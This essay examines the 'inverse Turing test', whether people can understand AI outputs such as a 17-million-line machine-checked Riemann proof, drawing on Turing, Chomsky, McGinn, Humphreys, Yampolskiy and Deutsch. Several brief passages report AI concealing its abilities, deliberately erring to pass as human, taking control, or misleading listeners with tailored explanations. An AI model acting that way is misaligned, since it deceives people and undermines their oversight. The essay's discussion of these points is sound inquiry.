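# The inverse Turing test: can people understand what machines produce?

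## What the inverse Turing test asks, and where it comes from

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can pass as a person in written conversation. The inverse Turing test is whether people can understand the scientific models, mathematical proofs, simulations and decisions that machines now produce.

A correct result can leave that question open. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four kinds of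 machine check finished the next day without an error. A week later, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the proof was still almost unreadable to the people who most wanted to read it. They are making progress, and *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) describes an overflowing lecture on it at Cambridge. But at the end of November mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true and could not yet explain why.

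### Turing's game, and how machines win it

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator sends them typed questions and must work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He guessed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly.

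Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have since gone well past that mark. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange messages with a person and a machine at once on a split screen, then say which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, in 56%. Without the persona, the figures were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa, so interrogators were still right less than 70% of the time, as Turing had forecast. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s used as a control,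 in 23% of games. In a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators picked the newer GPT-5 in 59%.

Interrogators mostly made small talk, and quizzed the witnesses on knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. One of the most reliable grounds for a correct verdict was that a witness did *not* know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures likeness to humans rather than intelligence. Turing partly anticipated this when he predicted that a machine in the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would give it away. A machine therefore does well at Turing's game by concealing whatever it does better than people, and the inverse test is about those concealed abilities.

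### A question without a pass mark

The name comes from the essay *The Inverse Turing Test: Navigating an AI-Created Complexity*. According to an unsigned summary, *Can Humans Comprehend the Complex AI Worlds We've Created?*, the essay begins with the spread of AI through medicine, finance and other fields, and the fear that people will neither understand nor control a world that AI steers. It describes human perception as always having been a kind of illusion that a limited brain puts together from limited senses. AI adds another constructed layer, and people who cannot comprehend it may end up in a "sub-reality" under forces they do not understand, like the prisoners in Plato's cave, who take shadows on a wall for the world. The inverse Turing test is whether people can find their way in the landscapes that AI creates.

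The comparison with the senses is weaker than it seems, because narrow senses do not by themselves imply a narrow understanding. Nobody can see X-rays, yet physicists have an excellent theory of them because instruments and mathematics make up for what the eye lacks. The dispute is over whether anything could make up for a lack of understanding in the same way.

A more practical problem is that the proposal has no judge, task or pass mark. Turing supplied a judge (the interrogator), a task (telling two witnesses apart by typed conversation) and a standard of success (how often the interrogator goes wrong), which is why two cognitive scientists could run his test three-quarters of a century later. Nobody could run the inverse test from the essay's description, which leaves open whose comprehension would count (one specialist's, a whole profession's, or that of anyone the machine's output affects)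 and what they would have to do to show it. "Finding one's way" is also a weak requirement, since a passenger can cross a city by underground railway without any idea of how the signalling works.

### Turing's joke and Lovelace's complaint

The worry is much older than the essay. Around 1951 Turing gave a talk in Manchester on what would follow if intelligent machines were a real possibility. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the passage at length. Turing supposed that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and that they would probably be mistaken. They would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", and so in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. He also predicted that machine thinking would soon outstrip human powers, that machines would sharpen their wits by talking to one another,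 and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, lists two versions of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) and points to a further typescript. This may be why the sentence about the intellectuals circulates in two wordings, one of which omits the clause about understanding.

Gonçalves reads the talk as Turing's satire on intellectuals who guard their standing, though Turing believed in the machines he described. On this reading, the remark is a joke about employment, but it also implies that if the machines keep improving, the work of understanding them never ends. Turing said this work would keep the intellectuals busy, but gave no view on whether they would succeed at it.

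Another line of thought, which treats human incomprehension as the sign of a machine mind, goes back to Ada Lovelace. She wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had not bothered to work out what they would do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci found that reply too easy and proposed a stricter standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can use its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions to explain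 how it produced that output.

The Lovelace Test specifies a judge, a task and a pass mark, which the essay does not. The designer tries to explain the machine's output, and the machine passes if the designer fails. This now works poorly as a test of minds, though. Engineers set up a training procedure that uses data to adjust a language model's billions of numerical settings, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot explain in any detail how the model arrived at a great many of its outputs, including foolish ones, so a machine can meet the third condition without doing anything creative. Turing had already allowed in 1950 that a team of engineers might build a machine that works "but whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors". He treated this as a point about engineering methods and drew no conclusion from it about thought.

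The Lovelace Test also concerns how an output was made, whereas the inverse Turing test concerns the output itself. A person can understand one without understanding the other. A mathematician may follow every line of a short proof and have no idea how the model found it. An engineer may know exactly which search procedure produced a strange antenna design and still be unable to explain why the antenna works.

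### Other tests with nearly the same name

Several tests with confusingly similar names are about telling people from machines. In Stuart Watt's "inverted Turing test", from *Naive Psychology and the Inverted Turing Test* (1996), the machine is the interrogator. It passes if it tells people and machines apart as a human judge would, with the same successes and mistakes. Watt was interested in whether a machine shares the ordinary human habit of attributing minds to others. People also often use the name "reverse Turing test" for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out, because a machine is the interrogator and a human has to prove they are human, as *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes. Khan (2025), in *The Inverse Turing Test*, uses the name "inverse Turing test" for the problem of telling humans from AI.

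Turing briefly considered another reversal, in which a man pretends to be a machine. The man would make "a very poor showing", Turing wrote, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. That contest measures whether people can match a machine. Losing it shows little about what they can understand, since a person can fully understand a proof they could never have found.

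### What counts as understanding an output

Turing's paper contains a better model for the inverse test than any of these. He noted that a version of his game with one witness instead of two was already in common use as the *viva voce*, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The candidate answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner keeps altering the case, and the candidate has to say what changes and why. In the inverse test, a person is the candidate and is examined on the machine's output.

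A candidate's performance in such an examination can usefully be divided into five grades, and a chess problem from the same paper is simple enough to illustrate them all. The interrogator has only a king, on its home square at the edge of the board. The machine has a king two squares in front of the interrogator's king and a rook in the far corner. The machine moves the rook to the interrogator's edge of the board and announces checkmate.

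To *check* the answer is to establish that it is correct, by confirming that the lone king is under attack where it stands and that each of its possible moves leads to a square under attack. A computer program can do this, and so can a patient person who has the rules but no feeling for chess.

A person *uses* the answer by playing the move and winning. Someone who trusts the source doesn't need to check the answer. Most people use most of their technology this way.

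To *predict* is to say what follows from the output, or what would happen if the case were slightly different. If the lone king had stood one square to either side, the same rook move would have given check but not mate, because the king could have escaped diagonally. Someone who sees that in advance understands more than someone who only checked that the original move was mate.

To *explain* is to give the reason in a form another person can follow. For example, a person could explain a checkmate by saying that the machine's king guards the three squares in front of the lone king and the rook covers the whole edge. Someone who can explain can usually also find errors, because they know the reason and can notice a step that doesn't fit it.

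To *extend* an idea is to apply it to new cases. From this one position, a good pupil learns the general method of driving the enemy king to the edge, bringing their own king opposite it and giving check along the edge. The pupil can then use that method from almost any starting position.

Full comprehension includes being able to predict, explain, find errors and extend. People can check or use something without fully comprehending it, and they had finished checking the Riemann proof when they had barely begun to explain it. The grades also do not form a strict order. Engineers use materials whose behaviour they can predict from long experience but cannot explain, and a person can explain the idea of a proof while trusting others to have checked the details. Each grade needs its own measurement, because a person's sense of having understood is a poor guide to any of them.

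### Four ways an output can exceed people

People may fail to understand an output because of its *length*. At one second per line and eight hours a day, a reader would need nearly 600 days to get through the Lean files of the Riemann proof, and would learn nothing at that pace. Length alone is a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are. Landymore reports that Alpöge admitted much of the bulk was deliberate and most of it is probably unnecessary.

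*Speed* is a different obstacle. A trading program may place thousands of orders before a supervisor has read the first. Each order may be simple, and an analyst may reconstruct the whole episode the following week, but that is too late to prevent the loss.

The *quantity* of what machines produce can be too much for people to understand, even if someone could understand each item. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recount that OpenAI released hundreds of AI solutions to open mathematical questions in October 2026. A field has a limited number of specialists with time to study them.

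Finally, people may fail to understand an output because it relies on *unfamiliar concepts*. A machine might organise a subject around concepts that no human has formed, in which case even a single short output, produced slowly, would make no sense to its readers. Whether this happens, and whether teaching can always fix it, is much harder to establish than an output's length.

These obstacles differ in what would remove them. A limit holds *in practice* if it binds people with the time and help they actually have, and *in principle* if it would remain with unlimited time and help. Speed and quantity are limits in practice almost by definition, since more time or more readers would overcome them. Unfamiliar concepts are the main candidate for a limit in principle, although people may be able to learn a merely new concept with a year of good teaching. Length may also be a limit in principle.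 Turing warned against assuming that once a mind has a fact before it, all the consequences of that fact "spring into the mind simultaneously". An immortal reader could check 17 million lines one after another and still have no explanation, if the argument had no shorter form that a mind could hold together. So anyone making a claim about human *cognitive reach*, meaning what a human mind can come to understand, has to state the time, tools and teaching they assume. Much apparent disagreement about the inverse test comes from people assuming different amounts of each.

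### Four positions

The remaining disagreement is about what people are able to understand and whether it matters if they don't. Someone can consistently doubt that people are able to understand much and still think this is not very important. Four positions have serious defenders.

One is that some of what machines produce, or will produce, lies permanently beyond human minds, whatever the time and teaching.

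The opposing view is that people can understand anything that can be explained, so every failure so far has come from a lack of time, effort or good explanation.

Others hold that checking an output is enough, because people can build on something that is correct or works reliably even if no one knows why.

De Toffoli and Duede take the opposite view, that an output nobody understands is unfinished. They hold that a proof in particular must be something people can share, follow and learn from to count as a proof.

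## The view that some machine outputs lie beyond human minds

Defenders of this view accept that time, teaching and better tools will help people understand much of what now looks obscure, but they expect that no one will ever understand some results. The length of the Riemann proof is not enough to show this, because its ideas may turn out to be few and teachable.

In *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story in the journal *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Chiang (2000) imagines what science would be like if this view were right. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years ago. "Metahumans", who had a gene therapy as embryos, now do the research and share it by a direct neural link. Journals print translations of it that puzzle even the most brilliant humans. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work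 instead. Some decipher metahuman publications, some take metahuman devices apart to find the physics behind them, and some observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. The observers use a portable neutrino detector that is itself a metahuman device, and humans still do not understand how it works.

These interpreters have had some success. Experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old genetics papers, and the editorial argues that humans may spot applications that metahumans overlook. But the interpreters cannot catch up, because in the story understanding is limited by how brains are built, and the therapy only works before an embryo's brain begins to form.

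### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that real minds have limits of this kind. He distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) bases the distinction on ordinary biology. The genetic endowment that lets a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevents it from growing wings, and the one that produces a mammal's eyes rules out an insect's. Chomsky sees no reason to exempt the mind, so whatever enables people to do physics should also prevent them from doing something else. In Chomsky and Moro's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he asks whether those who expect no such limit think we are "some kind of angels".

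What counts as a mystery depends on the species. A rat can learn to run a complicated maze, but it cannot be trained to turn right at every prime number, because it lacks the concept. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot. Chomsky adds that a differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple and wonder why we cannot solve them. He was not discussing AI, but a machine could be such an intelligence, and its results might then depend on a concept that people cannot form.

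The physicist David Deutsch holds that the search for better explanations has no limit. Chomsky replies that an infinite range can still leave things out, just as the infinitely many English sentences include no Greek ones.

This is a good argument that human understanding has some limit, but it does not show where the limit is, and it could be far beyond anything a machine will ever produce. The comparison with the body can also be used against the argument, since people cannot grow wings but can fly by building aircraft. Chomsky notes that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. So what people can do unaided is weak evidence of what they can do with tools.

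### McGinn's argument for cognitive closure

Showing that a particular question is a mystery takes more than general biology. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn tried to show this for consciousness. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. His example is a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation.

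McGinn thinks that people are in this position with regard to how the brain produces consciousness. His argument runs as follows.

- Some natural property of the brain must account for consciousness, since the alternative is a miracle.
- Introspection cannot reveal this property. People can observe their own experiences directly, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
- Perception of the brain cannot reveal it either. The senses present things in space, and McGinn argues that no spatial feature of the brain would make it intelligible that the brain is conscious.
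- Inference from what people perceive does not help. Scientists arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects, but explaining physical observations only ever calls for more physical concepts.
- People have no other way of forming concepts of this kind, so the property is closed to them.

On this account, the obstacle is the type of problem, not its size. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, so McGinn suspects that the theory explaining it is simpler than many theories people have already mastered. Larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts the way we do. The London Review of Books' *Too hard for our kind of mind* says that either we are not smart enough or "we're smart in the wrong way". If McGinn is right, a machine's output could be short and simple and still be impossible for any person to understand.

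Philosophers have raised several objections to McGinn's argument. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts that there could be a natural solution that humans cannot reach, but argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking we cannot reach it are incompatible with there being one. The title of *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) states another objection. People may be able to state a theory and work with it even if it still feels baffling to them.

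Chomsky's own history of physics contains a good example of this. Isaac Newton thought it "so great an Absurdity" that one body could act on another across empty space without contact, but his theory of gravity required it. According to Chomsky, scientists responded by giving up on an intelligible world and settling for intelligible theories about it. He takes this as evidence of a permanent mystery. But a physicist can use the theory of gravity to predict orbits, explain the tides, find a mistake in a calculation and work out a new case. That physicist would pass the oral examination described earlier, so people can understand something in the sense that matters for the inverse test even if it is a mystery in Chomsky's sense.

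McGinn's reasoning also does not extend to mathematical proofs, which are among the most obscure things machines now produce. He remarks that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to either perception or introspection, and he uses them as a model for a mind that might be able to solve the problem of consciousness. Nor does his reasoning imply that a machine could do better on consciousness. He leaves open whether the problem is closed only to minds like ours or to every possible mind, in which case no machine will solve it either.

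### Dogs and calculus

People often argue that human understanding has a limit by comparing us with animals. A dog cannot learn calculus no matter how well it is taught, and it doesn't know that it is missing anything. A person faced with the work of an advanced machine might be in the same position.

The usual reply is that humans have language and notation. A student learns calculus in steps. The teacher defines each new term using older ones, the symbols shorten long statements, and the student keeps intermediate results on paper instead of in memory. The teacher learnt the subject from books that took generations to write. A dog has none of this. It fails at calculus because nobody can give it the lesson, so its failure is evidence about minds without language and shows very little about minds that have it.

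A defender of the limit can answer that language also evolved and may have gaps that its speakers would struggle to notice. McGinn gives two apparent examples. A man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. Words do not help in either case. But the blind man can learn optics, predict how a prism will bend red light and find an error in a paper on the subject. He lacks the experience of seeing red, but he doesn't need it to understand the theory.

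To support the comparison with animals, someone would need to identify a concept that a machine's result depends on and that no sequence of definitions, examples and exercises could convey. Nobody has done so. A defender of the view can fairly reply that nobody could, since identifying the concept would require grasping it. This makes the view hard to refute, but failed attempts to learn something cannot confirm the view either, because the next attempt might succeed.

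### Humphreys on opaque computation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues for a limit that does not depend on alien concepts. His subject is computer simulation, in which a machine starts from a model of, say, the weather and works out its consequences in a huge number of small steps. He introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, and in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) he separates a weaker and a stronger sense of it. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. A proof you have only half read is opaque to you now, but may not be once you finish it. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those steps. Humphreys holds that most processes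 in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no one can examine and justify every step.

This leads to what Humphreys calls the *anthropocentric predicament*. Philosophers had almost always treated science as something humans do, with theories and instruments suited to human minds. Now that machines do part of the work, people have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their abilities. In what he calls the hybrid scenario, which he expected to last for the near future, scientists still design simulations to suit both the computer and the human user. In a fully automated science, nobody would need to consider the human user.

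Humphreys is right that nobody can follow all the steps, but people may still be able to understand the result. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer powerful enough to track every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce so much data that no one could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Humphreys uses this example to show that simulations call for new, higher-level descriptions. It also shows that knowing every step is not the same as understanding. Physicists understand a good deal about temperature without ever having tracked all the molecules in a glass. It therefore seems better to define opacity as *Opacity thought through* does, by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise.

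On that definition, opacity is a matter of degree, and people may be able to reduce it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, asks whether scientists can make an opaque process less opaque. Humphreys allows that they sometimes could. He writes that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation. He also says that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations, and he warns philosophers against relying on what is possible only in principle. His argument is therefore about people as they are, with the methods they now have, and does not show that any fact about the weather is permanently beyond them.

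Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other in this sense, and that people have no access to much of what goes on in their own brains. Despite this opacity, mathematicians learn each other's theorems.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the strongest claims about AI itself. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He defines *incomprehensibility* as the impossibility, for any human, of completely understanding any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He thinks both will be true of a superintelligent system, and supports this with several premises that vary greatly in quality.

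Yampolskiy begins with the size of the systems. Suppose a neural network decides on loans by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. If the lender reports all hundred with their weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it reports only the two most important, Yampolskiy considers the explanation inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. Lenders do face this difficulty, but he treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. "We would have approved the loan if you earned £3,000 more" leaves out nearly all of the hundred facts and may be exactly true. By Yampolskiy's standard, every explanation of a bridge collapse would also be inaccurate, because it would leave out most of what the bridge's atoms were doing.

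Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing anything. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model and still contain everything relevant, but some data cannot be compressed. An AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but he objects that it would then not make the best ones. This assumes that the best decisions have no short explanation, which is part of what he needs to prove.

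Another premise is that ideas require a minimum level of intelligence. Yampolskiy points to graduate entrance tests, on which prospective mathematics students average 163 in the quantitative section and prospective history students 148. He argues that the gap between a superintelligence and an adult is similar to the gap between an adult and a child who is told that storks bring babies, and perhaps larger. On this view, any concept that needs an IQ above 250 would be out of reach for everyone, because nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks people against each other and does not measure how hard ideas are or which ones a person would find easy. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, so rare that we would not expect anyone who has ever lived to reach it. The comparison with a child is also weak, because children grow up and learn where babies come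 from.

Yampolskiy also draws on the theory of computation, in which simple kinds of machine provably cannot do some things that more powerful kinds can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in an expression of any length. He suggests that people are in a similar position relative to a superintelligence, which might hold a trillion items in short-term memory where a person holds about seven. Yet he concedes that, given infinite time, people belong to the same class as these machines and fall short only in practice. People can already work with far more than seven items by writing them down. Greater memory and speed also need not make a mind qualitatively smarter. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a mind that does what human minds do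 but much faster and one that is qualitatively smarter. Only the second kind could produce outputs that people cannot understand even in principle.

Finally, Yampolskiy appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list it, some true statements can't be proved from it. If we match decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. Yampolskiy admits that this matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. The argument has a further problem, because once a program has reached a decision, the full record of its run proves that it reached that decision from that input, so this fact is never one of Gödel's unprovable truths. The record may be too long and shapeless to be useful as an explanation, but that difficulty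 is unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

There are still practical reasons for caution that don't depend on an impossibility theorem. Large systems are hard to explain briefly, short explanations leave things out, and a system that tailors its explanations to its listeners could mislead them.

### Strings with no short description

The comparison with compression rests on the mathematical fact that some strings have no shorter description, which is easy to prove. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only six shorter ones: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each shorter string can stand for only one of the eight, at least two of the eight have no shorter description.

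The shortage is much worse for longer strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ strings with under 990 digits. So fewer than one in a thousand of the thousand-digit strings has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ has a description half its length or less.

A counting argument shows that almost all long strings are incompressible, but almost all of them are also noise, like the record of a thousand coin tosses, and contain nothing to understand. The argument applies to strings picked at random, whereas people want proofs, designs and forecasts, which they choose because they are useful. Such outputs can look random and still have a short description, just as a million digits of pi can be printed by a short program.

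Proofs show even more clearly that compressibility is the wrong measure. A short program can go through every possible string in order of length, test whether each is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and stop at the first that passes. Mathematically, that program is a complete description of the shortest formal proof, however long the proof is, but reading the program would not teach anyone number theory. Yampolskiy himself quotes researchers who made the general point that this kind of complexity measures how much information a string contains, not how hard it is to understand.

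Incompressibility is more plausible for trained neural networks, which absorb much untidy detail from their data. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) describes AlexNet, an image classifier with over 60 million adjustable numbers. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski said that understanding the network would require some understanding of all of them. Yet he also found a single unit in a network that seemed to respond to faces, so at least that part could perhaps be described briefly. Another computer scientist, Cynthia Rudin, doubted whether anyone could be certain that such a unit detected faces. The counting argument cannot settle questions like this, so researchers have to study each network individually.

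### Theorems with enormously long proofs

Gödel announced a result in 1936 that seems closer to the obscure proofs of 2026. It compares a system of arithmetic with the next stronger one, which also covers sets of the objects in the weaker system. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) gives a version in which no computable function limits how much longer a theorem's shortest proof can be in the weaker system than in the stronger one. For example, some theorem has a proof of *n* steps in the stronger system but needs more than 2ⁿ steps in the weaker one, and the same is true for any other limit that a computer could calculate. Gödel never supplied a proof, and the first publicly known proof of his original claim about the number of steps appeared in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994).

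Some short statements have only very long proofs in a given set of axioms. A well-known example is the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement shorter than a googolplex of symbols". Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol (10¹⁰⁰) zeros. If such a short proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it exists, which would contradict the statement. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement by checking every shorter string and confirming that none is a proof, but this takes more than a googolplex of symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the earlier argument from consistency becomes a short proof.

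The logician Harvey Friedman found an example that does not refer to itself, a statement about finite branching diagrams, known as trees. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has a length of at least 2 raised to the power 2, raised to the power 2, and so on through a thousand 2s. It too has a short proof in a stronger system.

These theorems support the idea of a human limit less than they first appear to. Mathematicians understand both examples because they could move to the stronger system. If anything, this is evidence that a new idea can turn an impossibly long argument into a short one. No machine could output a proof of googolplex length anyway, because a googolplex has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

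A defender can correctly reply that every stronger system has its own short statements with enormous proofs, but a proof that no machine can write down is not a machine output. A machine-produced proof beyond human minds would have to be short enough for a computer to store but too long, in every possible formulation, for a person to grasp as a whole. That range is very wide, and there may well be theorems in it, but no one has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. The existing Lean proof sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, and neither Gödel's theorem nor the counting argument establishes how far below that limit the shortest proof lies.

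## The view that people can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can come to understand anything that any being, including a machine, can explain. Naval's *Explanations That Reach the Entire Universe* (2021), a podcast episode in which the writer Brett Hall presents Deutsch's ideas, has the slogan "We can understand anything that can be understood". The slogan is true by definition if it means "understood by people", but Deutsch's claim is stronger because it includes explanations that only an alien or a far superior AI might come up with.

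### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the claim that the brain's hardware is a *universal* computer, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concludes that people can think anything an artificial general intelligence could, apart from limits of speed and memory.

He then argues that technology can remove those limits. People have extended their memories since they first made tally marks, and whatever speeds up a machine's thinking could speed up ours. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage in which Deutsch cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

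Deutsch thinks no other mind could have a better way of explaining things. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them. Deutsch takes this to be the only way anyone can create knowledge, so an AI that created explanations would be doing what people do.

The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks aliens whose brains have suitable hardware might grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch replies that any such hardware must be a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. He argues that an artificial device could produce the same signals, so engineers could add one to a person who lacked the hardware.

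Deutsch concedes a lot here, because his claim is about what people could understand after engineers had altered their brains, while the inverse test is usually about people with the brains they have. One of the LessWrong commenters accepts that a gradually augmented future self could come to understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain everything to the present one.

Deutsch has no proof that people can solve every interesting problem, and he says that no experiment could refute his view. He argues that anyone who claims there is a limit must explain why it exists. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable statements, which no proof can settle, but he doesn't think even these prevent understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could name it and study its properties. They couldn't make some predictions, but they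 would still understand the laws. But McGinn tries to explain a limit with his argument for cognitive closure, so Deutsch has to show where that argument goes wrong.

### Following instructions without understanding them

The weakest step is the one from computing to understanding. Suppose a clerk receives the numbers 1071 and 462, with instructions to divide the larger by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and continue this way until the remainder is 0. The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, and the clerk reports the last one before 0, which is 21. This is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both, but the clerk need not know that. With enough paper and time, the clerk could carry out any program this way, including a language model, without learning anything from it.

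Several commenters on LessWrong make this objection. One commenter can imagine calculating a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without being able to say anything about the result. Another cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. This commenter also says they could have learnt to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten without knowing why anyone would want to.

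Software engineers know this problem well, because a computer can run a program that its maintainers do not understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes his doctoral research in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program. He analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained software.

Deutsch agrees that a person or machine can execute a procedure without understanding it. He uses "thinking" only for processes that can create explanations, and writes that all computer programs to date "have no idea what they are doing or why". The clerk lacks a short explanation of why the method works. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the remainder after subtracting 462 from 1071 as many times as possible. Each step therefore keeps the same common divisors while the numbers get smaller. A clerk who understands this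 can apply the method to new numbers and knows that an answer of 20 must be wrong, since 20 does not divide 1071. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) recommends studying understanding through abilities like these.

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of an earlier book, Deutsch (1996) also separates explanation from prediction. He imagines that an alien gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. If we gave it the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but we would have to understand the ship to fix it. Deutsch concludes that we would need explanations even to use the oracle. AI has weakened that conclusion, because current systems can also produce designs and proofs, but the distinction between explanation and prediction still holds.

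This answer leaves a gap in the argument. If the brain is a universal computer, it could run whatever program amounts to understanding a given idea. But Deutsch also needs people to be able to reach that understanding from the ideas they already have, by guessing and criticising, and no theorem about computers shows that they can. One LessWrong commenter suggests that inborn structures might constrain us forever, because we cannot wipe our brains and reload them. Deutsch thinks that inborn software is only a starting point and that people can change it. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about minds.

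His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, tested the conjecture by asking whether people at the lowest level of literacy could learn to explain quantum computing. In a national survey, 21–24% of Americans scored at this level, and Patel said that people at this level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said that they could learn, except for people with brain damage, because the others lack only the background and the motivation. He compared them to Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. But some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to migrate, quickly learnt languages they had never wanted to speak.

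Patel thought it simpler to suppose that people differ in ability. Deutsch can attribute almost any failure to learn to motivation or culture, so such failures are weak evidence against his view, and the evidence for it has to come from successes. Even if he is right, someone who would need years of study and a different culture to understand a machine's output does not understand it now.

### How a hard proof became a short one

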